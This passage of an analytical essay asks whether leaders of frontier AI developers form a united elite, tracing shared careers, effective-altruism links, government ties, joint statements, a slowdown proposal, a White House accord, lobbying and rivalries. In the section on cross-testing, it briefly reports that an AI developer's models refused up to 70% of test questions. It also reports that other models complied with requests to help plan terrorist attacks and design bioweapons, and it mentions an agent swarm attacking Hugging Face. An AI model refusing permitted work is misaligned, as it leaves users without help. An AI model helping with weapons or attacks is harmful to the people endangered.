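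C. Wright Mills would also have looked at the lawyers. Anthropic hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare its stock market listing. The firm had reportedly advised Anthropic since 2022, including on Amazon's investments, and had also worked on Google's listing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Lawyers at such a firm learn how the leaders of several technology companies think. But they are not allowed to pass one client's secrets to another, and companies in the same region often share a law firm.

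### Laboratories that began inside other laboratories

Shared careers link the developers much more closely than shared directors do. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders worked at OpenAI. Dario Amodei was a vice president of research there and Daniela Amodei a vice president of safety and policy, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Tom Brown, one of OpenAI's first 20 employees, left, worked at Google DeepMind and returned in 2018 to lead research engineering. Chris Olah joined from Google Brain that year, and Jared Kaplan was a research consultant while teaching physics at Johns Hopkins University, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*.

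The seven are a close group. Some of them met more than a decade ago, and none had left the company when it filed to go public, The Straits Times reported. Their shareholdings are also almost equal. Mint's figures for six of them range from 240.6 million to 244 million shares, and the chief executive has the fewest. They come close to meeting all of Meisel's conditions for a ruling group. But they all work at one developer, so their unity supports the rival-founders view at least as well as the united-group view.

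Other people have also left OpenAI to start laboratories. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023 with a team drawn largely from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman left Google in 2022, founded Inflection AI with Hoffman and others, and then took charge of AI at Microsoft, where Hoffman sat on the board.

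Staff below the top also move between companies. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, left for Anthropic in 2024. The Information's chart of 64 people with power at Anthropic, updated in November 2025, shows former OpenAI employees in several departments. In *OpenAI*, a similar chart from July 2026, Palazzolo notes that many of OpenAI's technical staff came from Google, DeepMind, Nvidia and Meta.

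The 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* shows how small the field used to be. It had six authors, from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google. Dario Amodei and Brown are now co-founders of Anthropic, where Leike also works. Shane Legg is a co-founder of DeepMind, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Five of the six now hold prominent positions across three rival developers.

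The leaders of AI laboratories came from a small pool, which explains ties that random draws from thousands of people couldn't produce. Perhaps a few hundred researchers worked on the subject in 2017, before it was profitable, so many of the people running the laboratories of 2026 would have known one another in 2017, whoever had ended up in charge. The same is true in any technical field that grows very quickly, so these careers don't show that AI leaders are closer than, say, the founders of the first biotechnology companies were.

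Career ties also extend beyond American companies. Dario Amodei worked for the Chinese company Baidu at its Silicon Valley laboratory in 2014 and 2015.

### The effective altruism connection

The best evidence that one circle has had a say at two developers comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to choose charitable causes. Many of its members came to see reducing the risks of advanced AI as one of the most important causes.

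In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

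Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year the Amodeis founded Anthropic. People close to the movement then helped fund the new company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on catastrophic risks, led its first round of $124 million that year, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, led the next round, of $580 million, in 2022. The two rounds raised $704 million, a small fraction of the more than $130 billion that Anthropic had raised before its listing, but this early money probably mattered more than its share suggests because Anthropic had no product to sell at the time.

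By the autumn of 2023, people with links to the effective altruism movement sat on the governing bodies of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before she joined OpenAI's board, and Tasha McCauley was on the board of a British effective altruism charity. They were two of the four directors who dismissed Altman. All five of Anthropic's first trustees had some link to the movement or to the charities it favours. They included Christiano, Zachary Robinson, who later headed the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Shah, who had been a managing director at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded.

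This looks like the loose form of the united-group view, and the events of that November tested it. According to Observer, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, but Amodei turned it down. Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The two sides shared friends and ideas, yet members of the circle did not act together when one of them badly needed help. This is only one case, and Amodei may have had good reasons to avoid a company in collapse. But it is hard to think of a moment when acting together would have benefited the group more, since a merger would have put the two developers under one management.

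The connection has since weakened in some places and strengthened in others. Of Anthropic's four trustees in late 2026, only Shah came from that world. Robinson's term had ended by January, when Anthropic (2026) announced a new trustee. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she did not identify with the movement's name and thought it outdated. But Karnofsky, by then her husband, joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on safety strategy, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported and the company confirmed. Christiano is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

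Christiano, an OpenAI director, knows Anthropic's leaders personally and once had a formal role in overseeing their company. He might make it easier for the two developers to agree on safety measures, or he might use what he knows of Anthropic to press OpenAI to do better. There is no evidence that he puts his friends' wishes ahead of OpenAI's interests, which the united-group view would require.

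### Between the developers and government

Six of the 20 people at OpenAI and Anthropic have held senior government posts or advised the government. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, ran the National Security Agency before joining OpenAI's board. Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Fontaine worked at the State Department and the National Security Council. Stubbs belongs to JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Liddell was a senior official in the first Trump administration.

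Christiano is still a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will take no part there in matters concerning OpenAI or in any model evaluation. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it also keeps one of the field's most experienced people away from the work where the government most needs them.

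Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved between several of these roles within a short time. A former judge on California's highest court, he co-led the state's working group on frontier AI and became a trustee at Anthropic in January 2026. He then stepped down to take a job at the company, according to Anthropic. Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic so that personal gain doesn't influence their judgment of it, but a trustee who hopes to work there later still has something to lose by opposing its leaders. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on the company, and he had few chances to in so short a time.

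This movement of people fits what Mills described, but there is little evidence that it leads to favourable treatment. Anthropic appointed Liddell on 13 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Two weeks later, the president he had served declared the company a risk to national security. Liddell's appointment did not prevent that, although he may have helped in ways nobody has reported.

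American companies that deal with the government have long recruited retired generals and officials, so six in 20 may be normal for the industry. Counting the same posts on the boards of the largest cloud and defence companies, for instance, would show whether AI developers stand out.

### What a common past leads to

When the founders of rival AI laboratories used to work together, that history is partly evidence of disagreement between them. People who leave to start a competitor are more likely than those who stay to have fallen out with their employer over something important, as Anthropic's founders did with OpenAI over safety.

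This doesn't apply to everyone who changed jobs, since many researchers moved for higher pay or more computing power and may have kept their friends. Friendships between researchers at different laboratories could prevent some quarrels, as among the French financiers Frank and Yasumoto studied. For example, they could make it easier to share a safety finding or settle a misunderstanding, even while the companies compete as hard as ever.

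Past ties have not prevented hostility between company leaders. Taylor chaired Twitter in 2022, when it sued Musk to make him complete his purchase of it. He now chairs OpenAI, which Musk has also fought in court. A researcher who recorded only the two men's past dealings would count them as a tie between OpenAI and Musk's xAI.

Developers' shared past has led them to agree most clearly on technical methods. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) showed that a system could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of its attempts, without anyone writing down what counts as success. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers developed the method together, some of them took it to Anthropic, and developers now use versions of it to train chatbots. The leaders of rival laboratories make similar products partly because they learned from one another, and they would continue to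 do so even without further contact.

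## Shared aims, joint action and open conflict

People who trained together and use the same methods can still want different things. Two of Meisel's three conditions for a ruling group, awareness of being a group and a common will to act, depend more on what leaders believe and do than on whom they know.

### What the leaders believe

Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, compared what AI leaders had written about technology and society. He chose 19 people, whom he called the "AI executive elite", mostly by the positions they held. They included the chief executives and chief technology officers of Nvidia and of the five companies with the largest shares of the generative AI market (Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic). They also included the managing partners of four large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic. He added Zuckerberg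 and Musk because of their influence and public profile. None of the 19 worked for a Chinese developer.

He then collected book chapters, opinion articles and blog posts by these people and kept 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, two by each of seven authors. Four of the authors, Altman, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai and Mustafa Suleyman, run companies or divisions that train AI models. The other three, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja, are venture capitalists.

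Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that supported or contradicted the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", his name for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He counted the labels per 1,000 words and gave some double weight. If *P* is a text's total for the doctrine and *A* is its total against, its adherence score is *P* − *A*. Its balance score is the smaller of *P* and *A*, divided by *P* + *A*. This score runs from 0 for a one-sided text to 0.5 for an evenly split one. A text with a *P* of 10 and an *A* of 5 scores 5 for adherence and 0.33 for balance.

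The leaders shared some beliefs. In ten of the 14 texts, they promised a nearly utopian future and described technology as the main or inevitable cause of progress. In 13, they acknowledged a risk and then justified it, played it down or offered a technical fix. The exception was Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, in which he acknowledged no risks.

But the scores varied so much that Pérez-Urbina concluded the elite was not a single bloc. Both of Andreessen's texts strongly supported the doctrine, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy strongly opposed it. The gap widened after the launch of ChatGPT. Five of the seven authors became more enthusiastic over time, but Suleyman became less so.

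Inferring beliefs from texts like these is risky because people write for an audience. Altman's two texts came out about two months apart in 2024, and the second was far more enthusiastic. The first was a Washington Post article about who will control AI and the second was a post on his own website, so the difference may reflect the occasion more than a change of mind. Pérez-Urbina himself warned against treating the scores as measures of belief. The study also left out Musk and Hassabis, who had published nothing long enough to qualify. It had no comparison group, such as drug company executives, who probably also follow the mention of a side effect by describing a better drug.

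A confidential survey avoids part of this problem, because respondents gain little by pleasing the public. For the best-known one, reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra questioned more than 600 founders and leaders of American technology companies. The founders mostly held liberal views on redistribution, social questions and trade, but conservative views on regulation, a combination that was rare among other rich and influential Americans.

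That result supports the united-group view, since the respondents shared a dislike of regulation but otherwise leaned left. But the survey covered technology companies of every kind and predates ChatGPT by several years. Since the survey, Musk and Andreessen have become prominent supporters of Trump. No later survey of this kind seems to cover the leaders of frontier developers. One would be hard to run, because researchers could not promise real anonymity to a few dozen famous people.

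### Agreements between rivals

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, but Musk's xAI did not. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum gives rivals a regular place to meet, much like the policy bodies that Domhoff studied. But the Forum is weak evidence of a common will to act, because it cannot stop a member from releasing a model and each member benefits separately from shared warnings about attackers.

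In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated by testing each other's models, but each also published the faults it found in its rival's. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic reported that two of OpenAI's models complied with requests to help plan terrorist attacks and design bioweapons. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test for false statements.

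The two companies cooperated again in December 2026. Researchers at each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, the companies said they had told the US government about the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and chosen not to publish their methods. They also promised to move their systems to stronger encryption in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cited Axios' view that the companies wanted to calm fears and coordinate what the public heard.

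Each company had good reason to keep such findings secret anyway, because an attacker could have used them. Their response on research is stronger evidence of a common front. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their work on cryptography. In their statement, the companies announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the report is right, two rivals jointly declined a request from a powerful part of their own government. This is one of the clearest signs of a common front, although it involved only two developers, both of which had been consulting the government closely.

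### The call to slow down

The largest show of agreement came on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a more capable swarm of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

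1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a standards body that would test models before release. Musk wrote "Dario is right". This was a striking change from his vocal criticism of Anthropic, though by then the company was one of his largest customers for computing power.

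The four men had agreed to less than it seemed. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei wanted the government to let rivals discuss safety without breaking competition law, while Altman thought companies could begin without an exemption. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but warned against letting a few entities control AI.

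Zuckerberg rejected the idea three days later. He argued that each laboratory already had enough reason to train its models safely, because customers would avoid agents that ignored their wishes and the company would be liable for any harm. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to improve its security without asking anyone else to do the same (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He also said that Meta was devoting most of its computing power to products instead of self-improving AI, so a limit on self-improvement would presumably have constrained it less than its rivals. Jensen Huang has said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can"; his company, Nvidia, sells chips to nearly all of these companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

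On 18 September, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claimed that the leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs traced the coordination to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that any company may slow down by itself, but argue that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

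American courts do not infer an illegal agreement merely because rivals behave alike. The plaintiffs have much the same problem as a researcher testing the united-group view. Both need evidence that shows whether four people were acting together or independently said similar things on the same day.

The leaders also struggled to get permission to coordinate. Andrew Ferguson, by then chair of the FTC, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. This opposition makes the episode harder to interpret, because developers that fail to agree on a slower pace may be disunited or may be obeying the law.

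### What the rivals signed

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and make a committee of independent directors responsible for the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings would bring Musk together with leaders from the Frontier Model Forum, which he had stayed out of.

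The signatories accepted no limit on the pace of development. In the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Zuckerberg, the one developer's chief who had refused to join four others in calling for a slowdown, had argued for almost exactly this two weeks earlier. The accord was therefore closer to his position than to theirs. Trump opposed new regulation and hosted the meeting, which probably explains the result better than Zuckerberg's influence over his rivals.

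Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. This does not necessarily mean that they disagreed. The accord is not legally enforceable, so signing it required little commitment. A signatory delaying a profitable release because the others held it to the agreement would be better evidence of a common will.

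### Laws and elections

The developers have often opposed one another over regulation. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Musk supported it, and after the bill was amended, Anthropic concluded that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, while OpenAI wanted federal rules to override state ones.

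OpenAI returned to the subject in June 2026 with *a blueprint for a federal framework*, arguing that the federal government has abilities no private company can match, such as access to classified intelligence. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that the blueprint appeared one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

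The story behind that order is some of the best evidence for the united-group view. In May 2026, Musk, Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump to drop an order that would have regulated frontier models, and Trump later issued a softer version. This account comes from the Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026), a hostile source, as its title shows. If the account is correct, two founders who often disagree worked together to block a rule and got much of what they wanted.

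The rivals also funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its main backers were Andreessen's venture firm and Brockman, who gave personally. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, advised on its creation. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had set up its own committees and planned to spend $65 million. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

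In the New York primary described earlier, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of a state AI safety bill, and he narrowly lost. Industry money went to more than one candidate, so much of it may have cancelled out. The committees that spent it were split over how much the state should regulate AI, which is a general issue in Domhoff's sense. This differs from the common practice of giving to both parties to keep on good terms with whoever wins, which would be consistent with a united group.

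### Public quarrels and the fight for staff

Some of the conflict is about reputation. On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and thought in many cases it should. Altman and Meta's Alexandr Wang then publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and Axios stood by its report. All three men said people should keep control, so the argument was mainly about which company the public should trust.

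Musk and Altman's dispute goes beyond their lawsuit over control of OpenAI. In August 2025, Musk's companies xAI and X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, claiming that an exclusive deal to put ChatGPT on the iPhone shut out competitors such as Grok. Musk called Altman a "liar", and Altman accused him of manipulating X to harm people he disliked, according to AFP's *Musk's XAI Sues Apple, OpenAI Alleging Antitrust Violations*.

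The developers also compete for researchers. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta hired several of them for its new laboratory that summer. In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets.

Pay is a good test of unity because employers share an interest in keeping it down. Between about 2005 and 2009, Apple, Google and several other technology companies acted on that interest by secretly agreeing not to recruit one another's staff. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over the agreement. A similar secret agreement could exist today, but it would be hard to reconcile with pay offers of $100 million.

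### Where they line up and where they split

| Issue | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to go on building frontier AI | All the developers | None |
| Internal controls and outside audits, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | No open opponent |
| Keeping cryptographic findings secret, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | No open opponent |
| A coordinated slower pace, 2026 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, with differences | Meta |
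| California's safety bill, 2024 | OpenAI, Google and Meta against | Musk for, Anthropic cautiously for |
| Whether states may regulate AI, 2025 | OpenAI for federal rules that override state ones | Anthropic against a ten-year ban on state rules |
| Candidates in the 2026 elections | Brockman and Meta, through separate committees | Anthropic |
| Hiring top researchers | Each company for itself | Each company for itself |

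Alliances also change from one issue to the next. Musk and Meta took opposite sides on California's bill in 2024, reportedly worked together against the executive order in May 2026, and split again over the slowdown that September. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about state laws but cooperated on cryptography. Pluralists would expect such shifting coalitions, although the same few companies appear in all of them.

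Defenders of the united-group view could reply that these leaders quarrel over rank but agree whenever the industry's freedom is at stake. Some of the evidence supports this. The lawsuits, the bidding for staff and the November argument were largely about who would gain the advantage, while the campaign against the executive order and the cryptography statement defended companies' freedom to build.

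But the reply fails on several other issues in the table. Developers split on the California bill, the ban on state rules, the slower pace and the elections, all of which concerned what governments or agreements might stop them from doing. They were most united on audits and secrecy, which threatened their freedom much less.

Anthropic is the clearest case against the reply. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in November that Congress pass binding rules on frontier developers, including risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The rules would also restrict Anthropic, and Amodei proposed them in the month that the company listed its shares.

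Sceptics can answer that a market leader often welcomes rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, and Amodei has acknowledged that people accuse him of trying to capture regulators. Even if he is using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors, the industry is still divided over how much it should be regulated. A better objection is that asking for a law that Trump and Hawley were unlikely to support carried little risk. Anthropic's $20 million donation to Public First Action is stronger evidence of division, because the company spent that money to oppose a committee that other AI leaders had funded.

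A narrower version of the reply still holds, because developers disagree about rules but none accepts a ban. In October 2025, thousands of people, including prominent AI scientists, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it was safe and had public support. No frontier developer's chief executive was among the original signatories. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This supports Mukunda's point that the leaders agree on going ahead, but people who have staked their careers and fortunes on AI would probably reject a ban even if they never consulted one another.
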